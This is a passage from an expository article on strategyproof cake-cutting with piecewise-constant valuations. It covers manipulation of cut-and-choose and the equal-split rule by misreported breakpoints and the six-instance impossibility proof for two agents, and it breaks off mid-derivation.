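# Strategyproof cake-cutting with piecewise-constant valuations: possible rules and impossibility theorems

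## The cake, the valuations and the conditions on a rule

Cake-cutting is the problem of dividing a resource among people who value its parts differently. The cake can stand for land, broadcast time, time on a shared server, or anything else that can be cut at any point and whose parts are not all alike. Hugo Steinhaus posed the problem in the 1940s, and mathematicians, economists and computer scientists have since found many procedures that give everyone a fair share. Most of these procedures assume that people report their preferences honestly, but someone who understands the procedure may do better by lying. Strategyproof cake-cutting is the search for division rules under which no one can gain by lying.

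*Truth, Justice, and Cake Cutting* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2010) began the search for rules that are both fair and strategyproof. It uses the strict definition of strategyproofness that is standard in economics, under which no agent can gain by lying, even if she knows exactly what everyone else will report. Many authors call such rules "truthful".

### Densities and pieces

The model represents the cake by the interval [0, 1] and the people by *n* agents. A piece of cake is a finite union of intervals, so one agent may receive several separate slices. Each agent *i* has a value density $f_i$, a function on the cake that is never negative, and her value for a piece *X* is the area under her density over that piece:

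$$V_i(X)=\int_X f_i(x)\,dx.$$

Values are therefore additive, so two disjoint pieces together are worth the sum of their separate values. A single point is worth nothing, so it does not matter who gets the endpoint of an interval. Multiplying a density by a positive constant does not change the agent's preferences. In *Cake Cutting*, Bei, Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent with density 1 on the left half and 2 on the right half, who has the same preferences as an agent with densities 100 and 200. We can therefore rescale every density so that the whole cake is worth 1 to each agent. An allocation is a list of disjoint pieces $A_1,\dots,A_n$, with $A_i$ going to agent *i*.

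An arbitrary density has no finite description, so an agent could not write hers down. One solution is to ask agents questions about particular intervals. The other is to allow only densities with a short description, usually step functions. A density is *piecewise-constant* if [0, 1] splits into finitely many intervals on each of which the density has a single height. The points where the height changes are its *breakpoints*. An agent reports such a density by listing her breakpoints and the height between each breakpoint and the next, as described in *Cake Cutting Algorithms for Piecewise Constant and Piecewise Uniform Valuations* (Aziz and Ye, 2013).

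Restricting valuations to step functions loses little realism, because step functions can approximate most natural densities as closely as one likes, as Bu, Song and Tao (2021) note in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms*. The restriction even strengthens negative results. Menon and Larson (2017), in *Deterministic, Strategyproof, and Fair Cake Cutting*, point out that an impossibility proved for step functions carries over to every larger class, such as piecewise-linear densities. A rule for the larger class must also work when every agent has a step function, and agents can still tell all the lies that were available before. A positive result carries over only to smaller classes, so a rule that works for one class of densities may fail for a larger one.

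A density is *piecewise-uniform* if it is piecewise-constant and takes only two heights, zero and one positive level. An agent with such a density cares only about how much she gets of the parts she wants. *Truth, justice, and cake cutting* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2013), the journal version of the 2010 paper, gives the example of access time to a backup server, where a user wants only the hours when her own computer is idle and values them equally. An agent is *hungry* if her density is positive everywhere.

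Two example agents illustrate the conditions that follow. Agent 1 has density 2 on [0, 1/4], density 1 on [1/4, 3/4] and density 0 on [3/4, 1], so she values the first quarter at 1/2, the middle half at 1/2 and the last quarter at 0. She is not hungry, and her density is not piecewise-uniform because it takes three different values. Agent 2 has density 1 throughout, so her value for any piece is its length. She is hungry, and her density is piecewise-uniform.

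### Fairness and efficiency

An allocation is *proportional* if every agent gets at least 1/*n* of her own value for the whole cake, that is, if $V_i(A_i)\ge \tfrac1n V_i([0,1])$ for every *i*. A weaker condition, *α-proportionality*, requires only α/*n* of that value, for some α between 0 and 1. Menon and Larson normalize the value of the whole cake to 1 and require that each agent get at least 1/*n* − ε, which is equivalent to α-proportionality with α = 1 − *n*ε.

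*Envy-freeness* compares an agent's piece with the other agents' pieces, not with the whole cake. It requires $V_i(A_i)\ge V_i(A_j)$ for all agents *i* and *j*, so no agent values another's piece above her own.

Neither condition is about efficiency. An allocation is *Pareto optimal* if no other allocation is better for someone and worse for nobody. It is *non-wasteful* if every part of the cake that somebody wants goes to an agent who wants it. (The definition of Bei and colleagues is worded a little differently. They forbid giving an agent cake that is worthless to her, and require separately that the rule hand out every part that somebody wants.)

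The table applies the four conditions to five ways of dividing the cake between the two agents above.

| Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 | Proportional | Envy-free | Non-wasteful | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1/2] | [1/2, 1] | 3/4 | 1/2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| [1/4, 3/4] | [0, 1/4] and [3/4, 1] | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
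| [0, 1/4] and [3/4, 1] | [1/4, 3/4] | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| nothing | [0, 1] | 0 | 1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| [0, 1/8] | [1/8, 1/4] | 1/4 | 1/8 | no | yes | no | no |

Cutting the cake in the middle and giving agent 1 the left half meets every condition. It is Pareto optimal because any allocation worth at least 1/2 to agent 2 leaves agent 1 a total length of at most 1/2, and no piece of that length is worth more than 3/4 to her. If agent 1 gets the middle half of the cake instead, the allocation is non-wasteful, since both agents hold only cake they want, but it is not Pareto optimal. Agent 1 could trade [1/2, 3/4] for [0, 1/4], giving up 1/4 and gaining 1/2, while agent 2 would exchange one quarter of the cake's length for another.

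When agent 1 holds the last quarter, it is wasted, because it is worthless to her and agent 2 values it. Giving agent 2 the entire cake is plainly unfair, but it is Pareto optimal, because any gain for agent 1 would have to come out of agent 2's piece. The allocation in the bottom row discards three quarters of the cake. It is envy-free, because each agent values the two small pieces equally, but agent 2 gets only 1/8 of the total value instead of the proportional share of 1/2. The allocation is therefore α-proportional only for α up to 1/4.

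That bottom row is possible only under *free disposal*, the assumption that a rule may leave some cake unallocated without penalty. Menon and Larson let a rule discard only cake that no agent values, whereas the main theorem of Bu and colleagues covers rules that may discard any cake. An impossibility theorem is stronger if it lets rules discard more, because it then excludes more rules. Another common restriction is that an allocation must have *connected pieces*, meaning that every agent gets a single interval. In the table, cutting in the middle satisfies this restriction, but the allocations that give someone both ends of the cake do not.

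Several of these conditions imply others. For example, an envy-free allocation of the whole cake is also proportional. Agent *i*'s values for the *n* pieces add up to her value for the cake, so at least one piece is worth 1/*n* of that value or more to her, and envy-freeness makes her own piece at least as good as that one. The argument still works if the unallocated cake is worth nothing to anybody, so Aziz and Ye list proportionality as a consequence of envy-freeness together with non-wastefulness. It fails if valuable cake is left unallocated, as the bottom row of the table shows.

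With two agents, the converse also holds: every proportional allocation is envy-free, even if some cake is discarded. If an agent values her own piece at half the cake or more, she values the other agent's piece at half or less, so she does not envy the other agent. Proportionality and envy-freeness are therefore equivalent when two agents share the whole cake.

With three or more agents, a proportional allocation can leave one agent envying another. Suppose two agents have flat densities and a third values only the last sixth of the cake. If the first agent gets [0, 1/3], the second [1/3, 5/6] and the third [5/6, 1], each gets at least a third of its value for the whole cake, but the first envies the second, whose piece is longer.

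Pareto optimality implies non-wastefulness. If a part of the cake that some agent values is unallocated, or goes to an agent who doesn't value it, giving it to the agent who does helps her and hurts nobody. When agents are hungry, each of them values every part, so non-wastefulness requires only that the rule allocate the whole cake.

### Rules, reports and incentives

A *rule* takes a reported density from each agent and returns an allocation. Economists call this a direct-revelation mechanism: all agents state their entire densities at the same time, and the rule makes the cuts. It is deterministic if the same reports always lead to the same allocation. Write $M_i(f_1,\dots,f_n)$ for the piece that the rule *M* gives agent *i*. The rule is strategyproof if, for every agent *i*, all densities $f_1,\dots,f_n$ and every alternative report $f_i'$,

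$$V_i\big(M_i(f_1,\dots,f_i,\dots,f_n)\big)\ \ge\ V_i\big(M_i(f_1,\dots,f_i',\dots,f_n)\big).$$

Agent *i* reports honestly on the left side of the inequality and lies on the right. The other agents' reports are the same on both sides, and the inequality must hold whatever those reports are, so it doesn't matter whether the other agents are honest.

Both sides use $V_i$, her value under her *true* density. Proportionality depends on the reports, since they are a rule's only input. As Bu and colleagues specify, a proportional rule is one whose allocations are proportional with respect to the *reported* densities. An agent who lies therefore loses the guarantee of a proportional share by her true density. If agent 1 of the example reports a flat density, a proportional rule need only give her a piece of length 1/2. That piece could be the right half of the cake, which is worth only 1/4 to her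 under her true density.

An agent who reports truthfully keeps her fairness guarantees whatever the others report, because whether she receives her 1/*n* share and whether she envies anyone depend only on the allocation and her own density. Pareto optimality depends on every agent's density, so a single false report can produce an allocation that is optimal for the reported densities but inefficient for the true ones.

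The inequality also links the pieces a rule assigns on different profiles of reports, because a report that is a lie for an agent with one density is honest for an agent with another. Suppose the reports $f_1$ and $f_2$ give agent 1 the piece $A_1$. If her true density were *g* and agent 2 still reported $f_2$, she could get $A_1$ by reporting $f_1$. A strategyproof rule must therefore give her a piece that she values at least as highly as $A_1$ when she honestly reports *g*. Fairness partly determines the allocation on each profile, and strategyproofness then constrains the allocations on profiles that differ in one agent's report. An impossibility proof identifies a set of profiles on which these constraints cannot all be satisfied.

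Each of the two demands is easy to meet on its own. A rule that always gives agent 1 the left half and agent 2 the right half is strategyproof because it ignores their reports, but it leaves agent 1 with nothing she values if she wants only the right half. Bei and colleagues mention an even simpler rule, which gives nobody any cake. This rule is strategyproof and envy-free, so they require a rule to allocate every part that somebody wants. Proportionality excludes the empty allocation without any extra assumption.

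### Cut-and-choose and the 2010 question

The oldest fair procedure for two agents is cut-and-choose. Agent 1 cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally, agent 2 takes the piece she prefers, and agent 1 gets the other. A rule in the sense above can carry out both steps using the agents' reports. It cuts the cake at the point that halves agent 1's reported value and gives agent 2 the side that is worth more according to her report. The result is proportional and envy-free, because agent 1 gets exactly half of her value and agent 2 gets at least half of hers.

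The chooser has no reason to lie, because her report doesn't affect where the cut falls and honesty gets her the better side. Chen and colleagues show that the cutter, however, can gain by lying. Suppose the cutter has a flat density, so she wants as much cake as possible, while the chooser wants only the interval [0, ε] for some small ε. If the cutter is honest, the cut falls at 1/2, the chooser takes the left half, and the cutter gets 1/2. If the cutter instead reports that [0, ε] and [ε, 1] are worth the same to her, the cut falls at ε, the chooser takes [0, ε], and the cutter gets 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, the lie raises her value from 0.5 to 0.99. The lie is also easy to express as a step function, since it takes only one invented breakpoint and two invented heights.

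In this example the chooser loses nothing, because she gets all the cake she wants either way, but in other cases the cutter's lie can hurt her. Suppose agent 1 of the table is the cutter and agent 2 is the chooser. If agent 1 reports honestly, the cut is at 1/4, agent 2 takes the right-hand piece, worth 3/4 to her, and agent 1 gets 1/2. If agent 1 claims to want [0, 0.98] uniformly and the rest not at all, the cut moves to 0.49. Agent 2 still prefers the right-hand piece, but it is now worth 0.51 to her, and agent 1's value rises to 0.74. The chooser still gets her proportional share, but she loses nearly everything she would have had above it to the cutter.

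The cutter can lie this well only if she knows what the chooser wants. If she guesses wrong, she may end up with less than half, so cut-and-choose does discourage lying in a weaker sense. But a rule is not strategyproof if an agent can gain by lying on even one profile, even if she would need to know the other agent's valuation to find that lie.

In 2010, it was hard to study whether a better rule existed for densities in general because, even with honest agents, no known deterministic procedure was sure to find a proportional and envy-free allocation for more than four agents in a bounded number of steps. Chen and colleagues therefore turned to classes of densities for which fair allocations are easy to compute. A bounded procedure for any number of agents followed in 2016, but its bound was astronomically large. *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Aziz,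 2026) reduced the number of questions to the order of $n^6\log n$ for arbitrary densities. The remaining problem is to give agents an incentive to report their valuations honestly.

Chen and colleagues found a deterministic rule for piecewise-uniform densities that is strategyproof, proportional and envy-free. They next asked whether any deterministic rule is both strategyproof and fair for piecewise-constant densities, where agents may report arbitrary step functions. Proportionality is the fairness condition to check first, because every envy-free rule that allocates the whole cake is also proportional. If no strategyproof rule is proportional, then no strategyproof rule that allocates the whole cake is envy-free. The 2013 version of their paper still listed the question as open and allowed that no such rule might exist. Bu and colleagues later proved that none exists, even for two hungry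 agents.

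## How cutting the cake at reported breakpoints invites manipulation

If everyone is honest, piecewise-constant valuations make fair division easy. The rule can cut the cake at every breakpoint the agents report. Each agent's value density is then constant within each resulting interval, so the agent values equal lengths of that interval equally. The rule can treat each interval as a uniform good and only has to decide how much of it each agent gets. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, call these intervals "uniform segments".

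In the previous section's example, agent 1 has breakpoints at 1/4 and 3/4, and agent 2, whose density is flat, has none. The pooled breakpoints cut the cake into three goods, [0, 1/4], [1/4, 3/4] and [3/4, 1]. Agent 1 values them at 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

Aziz and Ye build two rules on this construction. In one, the agents consume the intervals at equal speed, each starting where her density is highest. The other maximises the product of the agents' values. Both rules calculate what length of each interval an agent should get, then take that length from any part of the interval. Aziz and Ye point out that the choice of part is harmless if the agents report truthfully, because each agent's density is then uniform within every interval. But if an agent has concealed a breakpoint, she values some parts of the interval more than others, so it matters which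 part she gets.

### Goods that exist before anyone reports

Economists also study how to divide goods that exist in advance, such as tanks of different fuels. Each agent's private information is then one value for each good. Menon and Larson describe this as a special case of cake-cutting with step functions, in which all agents have the same breakpoints.

With fixed goods, a rule can be both fair and strategyproof simply by giving each of the *n* agents 1/*n* of every good. Nobody envies anybody because the bundles are identical, and each agent gets exactly 1/*n* of her value for the whole. No lie can help because the reports don't affect the allocation. Research on fixed goods has therefore focused on efficiency. Bu and colleagues cite a strategyproof rule by Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel that gives every agent at least 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the value she would get in the allocation that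 maximises the product of the agents' values.

Impossibility theorems for fixed goods carry over to cake-cutting, because a cake-cutting rule must also handle agents who share breakpoints. Menon and Larson note that the positive results do not always carry over. With fixed goods, an agent can misstate only how much she values each one, but with a cake she can also misstate where one good ends and the next begins. Aziz and Ye make the same comparison with house assignment, where everyone knows what the houses are. In cake-cutting, only the agent knows where her density changes height, so the goods depend on the agents' reports.

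### The equal-split rule

The simplest cake-cutting rule of this kind gives each agent 1/*n* of every interval between pooled breakpoints. A deterministic version must also specify which part of each interval each agent gets. The equal-split rule, which Bu and colleagues analyse, assigns the slices of every interval from left to right in order from agent 1 to agent *n*.

In symbols, let $x_1<\dots<x_{k-1}$ be the pooled breakpoints, with $x_0=0$ and $x_k=1$, and let $\ell_j=x_j-x_{j-1}$ be the length of the *j*th interval. From that interval, agent *i* gets

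$$\left[x_{j-1}+\frac{i-1}{n}\,\ell_j,\;\; x_{j-1}+\frac{i}{n}\,\ell_j\right].$$

The result is envy-free with respect to the reported densities. Suppose agent *h* reports the height $c_j$ on the *j*th interval. Every slice of that interval has length $\ell_j/n$, so by her report it is worth $c_j\ell_j/n$, whoever gets it. Adding up the slices in agent *i*'s piece gives

$$V_h(A_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{c_j\,\ell_j}{n}=\frac{1}{n}\,V_h([0,1])$$

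for all agents *h* and *i*. Every agent values all *n* pieces equally, so nobody envies anyone and everyone gets exactly her proportional share. Bu and colleagues call such an allocation perfect.

For the two agents above, the rule gives agent 1 the left half of each interval: [0, 1/8], [1/4, 1/2] and [3/4, 7/8]. She values these slices at 1/4, 1/4 and 0, for a total of 1/2. Agent 2 gets the right halves, which have a total length of 1/2.

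Hartman and colleagues point out two drawbacks that the rule has even when agents are honest. First, it needs many cuts. If ten agents each report twenty breakpoints and no two coincide, the rule divides the cake into 201 intervals and gives every agent a slice of each. Second, it is inefficient, because an honest agent never gets more than 1/*n* of her value. In the example, both agents get 1/2, although a single cut in the middle would be better for agent 1 and no worse for agent 2.

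### Hiding a breakpoint

Suppose agent 1 has density 1 on [0, 1/2) and density 1/2 on [1/2, 1], while agent 2 has a flat density and reports it honestly. Agent 1 values the whole cake at 3/4. If she also reports honestly, the rule cuts the cake at 1/2 and gives her [0, 1/4] and [1/2, 3/4], which are worth 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.

If she reports a flat density instead, there are no breakpoints, so the rule treats the whole cake as uniform and gives her the left half. That half contains all the cake on which her density is high and is worth 1/2 to her. Hiding one breakpoint therefore raises her share of the cake's total value from one half to two thirds.

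The table compares the honest report with four false ones. Agent 2 reports a flat density throughout.

| Breakpoints agent 1 reports | Agent 1 gets | True value to agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (honest) | [0, 1/4] and [1/2, 3/4] | 3/8 |
| none | [0, 1/2] | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | [0, 3/8] and [3/4, 7/8] | 7/16 |
| 1/4 | [0, 1/8] and [1/4, 5/8] | 7/16 |
| 1/4 and 1/2 | [0, 1/8], [1/4, 3/8] and [1/2, 3/4] | 3/8 |

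Moving the breakpoint to 1/4 or 3/4 helps her, though less than hiding it. Adding a false breakpoint at 1/4 while still reporting the true one gains her nothing. Bu and colleagues explain that if an agent reports all her true breakpoints, her density is constant on every interval the rule divides, however many false breakpoints she adds. She therefore gets exactly 1/*n* of the value of each interval, so every profitable lie under the equal-split rule omits at least one true breakpoint.

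With more agents the gain can be larger. Bu and colleagues consider an example in which agent 1 has density 1 on [0, 1/*n*) and density 1/2 on the rest, while the others report flat densities. She receives a value of $(n+1)/(2n^2)$ if she reports truthfully and 1/*n* if she reports a flat density. With ten agents, these values are 0.055 and 0.1. If her density on the rest of the cake is close to zero instead of 1/2, she gets almost everything she values by reporting a flat density, nearly *n* times what she would get by reporting truthfully.

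#### A lie without risk

Bu and colleagues show that under the equal-split rule, if agent 1's density never rises from left to right, reporting a flat density can never hurt her. She can therefore misreport safely without knowing anything about the other agents, unlike a cheating cutter in cut-and-choose.

Suppose she reports a flat density, whatever the others report. Their breakpoints cut the cake into intervals, and she gets the leftmost 1/*n* of each. Since her true density never rises, she values the leftmost slice of an interval at least as much as any other slice, so she gets at least 1/*n* of her value for each interval and for the whole cake. A truthful report would have given her exactly 1/*n*, so the lie never leaves her worse off. She gets strictly more than 1/*n* whenever one of her hidden breakpoints falls strictly inside one of the intervals. Hiding a breakpoint makes no difference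 if another agent reports one at the same place, because the cake is cut there anyway.

Hartman and colleagues observe that agent 1 can safely delete any breakpoint where her density is higher on the left, even if her density rises elsewhere. She can even delete all her downward steps at once, if she reports all her upward steps. Her density then never rises inside any interval that the rule divides, so the argument above applies to each interval separately. Agent *n* always gets the rightmost slice, so by symmetry she can safely hide her upward steps.

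Whether agent 1 gains by reporting a flat density depends on the direction of the step. If her density is 1/2 on the left half of the cake and 1 on the right half, and agent 2 reports a flat density, she still gets 3/8 by reporting honestly. Reporting a flat density instead gets her the left half, which is worth only 1/4 to her.

An agent in the middle of the order can also gain by hiding breakpoints, but she may risk getting less than if she had been honest. Suppose agent 2 of three has density 1 on the middle third of the cake and 1/2 elsewhere. If she reports truthfully, she gets a third of 2/3, or about 0.22. If she instead reports a flat density and the others do too, she gets the middle third, worth about 0.33. But if one of the others reports a breakpoint at 1/2, the rule divides the two halves separately and gives her [1/6, 1/3] and [2/3, 5/6]. Both slices lie just outside the middle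 third, so together they are worth only about 0.17.

#### What the lie costs the others

These lies do not harm honest agents. All of an honest agent's breakpoints are in the pool, so her density is constant on every interval. The calculation that proved envy-freeness therefore applies to her no matter what the others report. She gets exactly 1/*n* of her value and envies nobody.

The liar's gain comes from the inefficiency of the honest allocation. In the running example with densities 2, 1 and 0, agent 1 can report a flat density and get the left half of the cake, raising her value from 1/2 to 3/4. Agent 2 still gets a length of 1/2. The lie leads to a single cut in the middle, which is Pareto optimal. The equal-split rule is objectionable because it gives this gain to whoever misreports, and because the size of the gain depends on whether her density suits her place in the order. Whoever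 runs the rule also cannot rely on the reports being true.

#### Other ways of placing the slices

The fixed order makes the lie easy, but Aziz and Ye prove that agents can manipulate any deterministic rule that gives each agent an equal share of every pooled interval, wherever the rule places the shares. Two agents are enough to show this. Suppose agent 1 wants only [0, 0.2] and agent 2 reports that she wants only [0.6, 1]. The rule gives agent 2 a set *A*, which is half of [0.6, 1].

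Suppose agent 2 really wants only *A*. If she says so, the boundaries of *A* become breakpoints and she gets half of *A*, but if she claims to want all of [0.6, 1], she gets all of *A*. Under the equal-split rule, *A* is [0.8, 1], so she lies by hiding the breakpoint at 0.8 and inventing one at 0.6. Another placement would produce a different *A*, but an agent who wanted exactly that set could again double her value by overstating what she wants.

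Both agents in this proof have piecewise-uniform densities, so dividing every pooled interval equally is not strategyproof even in the class for which Chen and colleagues found a fair and strategyproof rule. Changing the left-to-right order from interval to interval can make lies riskier, and placing the slices at random removes the expected gain from lying, but every deterministic placement leaves some opportunity to gain.

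### Lies about breakpoints and lies about heights

According to Menon and Larson, strategyproof cake-cutting is difficult because an agent can misreport both her breakpoints and the heights of her density between them. It is easy to rule out either kind of lie on its own.

The equal-split rule uses the reported heights only to locate the breakpoints. An agent who reports the right breakpoints but the wrong heights gets the same piece as if she had been honest, so agents can manipulate the rule only by lying about breakpoints.

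When the goods are fixed, agents cannot manipulate the division by lying about breakpoints, but a rule that divides the goods according to reported values may still reward lies about heights, as market-based rules do. Giving everyone 1/*n* of each fixed good prevents both kinds of manipulation, because neither the goods nor the shares depend on the reports. This suggests an obvious repair for cake-cutting, which is to fix the goods in advance there too.

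### A grid that ignores the reports

The repair works if the designer knows a finite set of points that contains every breakpoint any agent could have, a case Aziz and Ye consider. For example, users of a shared server might value every minute within the same clock hour equally. The designer can then cut the day into hours and give each of the *n* users 1/*n* of every hour. This rule is strategyproof because it ignores the reports, and it is proportional and envy-free because each user's density is constant within each hour.

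Without such knowledge, the designer might choose a fine grid to limit the effect of the breakpoints. For two agents, suppose the designer divides the cake into *m* cells of equal length before anyone reports, then gives agent 1 the left half of every cell and agent 2 the right half. Neither agent can gain by lying, and each always gets a total length of 1/2, but an agent who values only the other agent's halves gets nothing. For example, if agent 2 wants only the interval $[0, \tfrac{1}{2m}]$, agent 1 gets all of it.

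If every density lies between two positive heights *l* and *L* and has at most *b* breakpoints, we can bound the damage from manipulation. The bound below is a direct calculation, not a published theorem.

Consider one agent and one cell. If none of her breakpoints lies inside the cell, her density is constant there and she gets exactly half of the cell's value. At most *b* cells have one of her breakpoints inside. Such a cell has length 1/*m* and is worth at most *L*/*m* to her. At worst she gets nothing from it and falls short of half its value by *L*/(2*m*). Her total shortfall is therefore at most *bL*/(2*m*). The whole cake is worth at least *l* to her, so as a fraction of its value the shortfall is at most *bL*/(2*ml*), and

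$$\frac{V_i(A_i)}{V_i([0,1])}\;\ge\;\frac12-\frac{bL}{2ml}.$$

With at most three breakpoints, heights that differ by a factor of at most four and a grid of 600 cells, the bound is

$$\frac12-\frac{3\cdot 4}{2\cdot 600}=0.49.$$

Each agent is guaranteed 49% of her value, so the rule is 0.98-proportional on this class of densities. The true guarantee is slightly better, because an agent with a positive density gets some value from every cell. The two halves of a cell differ in value by at most (*L* − *l*)/(2*m*), and she falls short of half the cell's value by at most half that difference. The same calculation then guarantees her $\tfrac12-\tfrac{b(L-l)}{4ml}$, or about 0.496, of her value.

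The drawback is the large number of cuts. If the cake is a day of server time and the grid has 600 cells, the two users alternate every 72 seconds. The shortfall is inversely proportional to the number of cells, so reducing it to a tenth requires ten times as many cells.

#### Why no single grid is fine enough

The designer must choose the grid before seeing the densities. However large *m* is, some step function does badly on that grid. The calculation also fails if we drop either of its two restrictions.

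If the heights are unbounded, one breakpoint is enough. Suppose there are 600 cells and agent 2 has density 60,000 on [0, 1/1200] and density 1 elsewhere. She is hungry, but the rule gives her less than 1% of her value, because almost all of it lies in the left half of the first cell.

If the heights are bounded but the number of breakpoints is not, an agent's density can alternate in step with the grid. If agent 2 has density 4 on the left half of every cell and density 1 on the right half, she gets 1/5 of her value. A finer grid doesn't help, because her density could alternate the same way within the smaller cells.

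A minimum distance between breakpoints can replace both restrictions. Aziz and Ye state that it is enough for a nearly proportional strategyproof rule, and the fixed grid shows why. Suppose that every stretch on which an agent's density is constant, including those at the two ends of the cake, has length at least *s*. Each stretch consists of complete cells except for at most one partial cell at each end, so the agent gets a length of at least $\tfrac12(d-\tfrac2m)$ from a stretch of length *d*. This is at least a fraction $\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{ms}$ of the stretch, so the agent gets at least the same fraction of the whole cake's value, whatever the heights. With *s* = 1/20, 2,000 cells guarantee 49%. But the class of all step functions contains densities with arbitrarily short stretches, so this condition does not lead to one grid for the whole class either.

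If the designer used a finer grid for agents who report many breakpoints or very unequal heights, and a coarser one for agents who don't, the cuts would again depend on the reports. For example, suppose agent 1 has density 1 on the left half of the cake and 1/2 on the right half. With an even number of cells, she gets a value of 3/8. If a flat report produced a grid with a single cell, she could report a flat density and get the left half, which she values at 1/2, just as she does by hiding her breakpoint under the equal-split rule.

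The fixed grid belongs to a larger family of rules that are strategyproof because they ignore the reports. Bu and colleagues also mention a strategyproof rule that uses the reports, in which agents vote between two allocations fixed in advance. No agent can gain by voting dishonestly, but an agent may value her piece at zero in both allocations. Bu and colleagues know of no "natural" strategyproof rule for step functions. The strategyproof rules they list either ignore at least one agent's report or cannot guarantee every agent a piece of positive value.

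No allocation fixed in advance is proportional for all step functions. A rule that guarantees each agent half of their value must therefore base its cuts on the agents' reports without giving either agent a reason to misreport a breakpoint.

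## Why no deterministic rule is both strategyproof and proportional

Biaoshuai Tao presented a proof in 2022 that no such rule exists, and Bu and colleagues, of whom Tao is one, published an extended version in 2023. Their theorem answers the question that Chen and colleagues raised in 2010:

*For two agents with piecewise-constant densities, no deterministic rule is both strategyproof and proportional. This holds even if both agents are hungry and the rule may leave any part of the cake unallocated.*

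Earlier impossibility theorems needed some further condition, such as connected pieces or the absence of waste, but this one does not. It applies even if the rule can cut the cake into any finite number of intervals, treat the two agents differently and use unlimited computation time. Since the agents are hungry, the conflict does not come from parts of the cake that one of them considers worthless. The theorem also allows free disposal, so throwing disputed cake away cannot make a proportional rule strategyproof.

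The theorem also excludes strategyproof, envy-free rules that allocate the whole cake, since any such rule would be proportional. Bu and colleagues also show that no deterministic strategyproof rule is even 0.974-proportional, so slightly weakening proportionality doesn't avoid the conflict.

### How the proof is built

Suppose a strategyproof and proportional rule *M* exists for two hungry agents. The proof applies *M* to six instances, each with one density per agent. Only one allocation is compatible with both properties in each of the first five instances, and none is in the sixth.

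Let |*S*| be the total length of a piece *S*, and let ε be any positive number up to 0.1. Its main purpose is to keep the agents hungry, so on a first reading a reader can treat a height of ε as almost zero.

Most of the densities depend on pieces that *M* has allocated. In Instance 1, *M* gives $X_1$ to agent 1 and $X_2$ to agent 2. In Instance 3, *M* divides each of these pieces again, giving agent 1 $X_{11}$ from $X_1$ and $X_{21}$ from $X_2$, and giving agent 2 $X_{12}$ and $X_{22}$. All four parts have length 1/4. The reader can picture them as the four quarters of the cake from left to right, but the proof works wherever they lie.

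In the table, each density appears as its four heights on $X_{11}$, $X_{12}$, $X_{21}$ and $X_{22}$, in that order.

| Instance | Agent 1's heights | Agent 2's heights | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Both need half the length |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | ε, ε, 1, 1 | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Agent 2 could report a flat density |
| 3 | ½, ½, 1, 1 | ε, ε, 1, 1 | $X_{11}$, $X_{21}$ | $X_{12}$, $X_{22}$ | Both need half their value, and agent 1 of instance 2 could report this density |
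| 4 | 1, ε, 2ε, ε | ε, ε, 1, 1 | $X_{11}$, $X_{21}$ | $X_{12}$, $X_{22}$ | Agent 1 could report her density from instance 3 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 − ε, ε, 1, 1 | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Agent 2 could report her density from instance 2 |
| 6 | 1, ε, 2ε, ε | 1 − ε, ε, 1, 1 | – | – | No allocation satisfies all the conditions |

In most of these steps, the proof derives a maximum length and a minimum value for an agent's piece. The minimum value comes from strategyproofness. If she could get a certain piece by lying, she must get one worth at least as much to her by reporting truthfully. When only one piece is short enough and valuable enough, the rule must give her that piece.

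### Instances 1 and 2: the two halves

In instance 1, both agents have density 1 everywhere, so each values a piece at its length. Proportionality therefore requires that agent 1's piece $X_1$ and agent 2's piece $X_2$ each have length at least 1/2. The pieces cannot overlap, so each has length exactly 1/2 and together they cover the cake. Both are finite unions of intervals, so a density that is constant on each piece is piecewise-constant, and the proof can use it in the next instance.

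In instance 2, agent 1 still has a flat density. Agent 2 has a small density ε on $X_1$ and density 1 on $X_2$, the half she received in instance 1. Agent 1 needs a length of at least 1/2, which leaves agent 2 at most 1/2. If agent 2 reported a flat density, the reports would be the same as in instance 1, and the rule would give her $X_2$, which is worth 1/2 to her under her true density. Her honest report must therefore also get her a value of at least 1/2.

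Since her density is 1 on $X_2$ and lower elsewhere, $X_2$ is the only piece of length at most 1/2 worth that much. (Here and below, pieces that differ only in finitely many points count as the same.) Agent 2 gets $X_2$, and agent 1 needs all of $X_1$ to reach her proportional share.

The equal-split rule already fails strategyproofness at this point. In instance 1 it gives agent 1 the left half and agent 2 the right half. In instance 2 it cuts the cake at the reported breakpoint 1/2 and gives agent 2 the right-hand part of each half, which is worth (1 + ε)/4 to her. She could get almost twice as much by reporting a flat density.

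### Instance 3: each agent gets half of each half

Agent 2 keeps the density she had in instance 2. Agent 1 now has density 1/2 on $X_1$ and 1 on $X_2$, so both agents prefer $X_2$, but agent 2's preference is much stronger.

The proof first shows that agent 1's piece in instance 3 has length at most 1/2. In instance 2 her density is flat, so she cares only about length, and she gets exactly 1/2. If the rule gave her more than 1/2 in instance 3, she could gain in instance 2 by reporting her density from instance 3, which would violate strategyproofness.

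Let *a* be the length agent 1 gets from $X_1$ and *b* the length she gets from $X_2$. She values the whole cake at 3/4, so she needs a value of at least 3/8. Agent 2 values the whole cake at (1 + ε)/2 and needs (1 + ε)/4. Agent 2 can get at most what agent 1 leaves. This gives three inequalities:

$$a+b\le\tfrac12,$$

$$\tfrac12a+b\ge\tfrac38,$$

$$\varepsilon\left(\tfrac12-a\right)+\left(\tfrac12-b\right)\ge\tfrac{1+\varepsilon}{4}.$$

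Doubling agent 1's proportionality condition gives $a+2b\ge\tfrac34$, and subtracting $a+b\le\tfrac12$ leaves $b\ge\tfrac14$. Agent 2's condition is equivalent to $\varepsilon a+b\le\tfrac{1+\varepsilon}{4}$. Subtracting this from agent 1's condition gives

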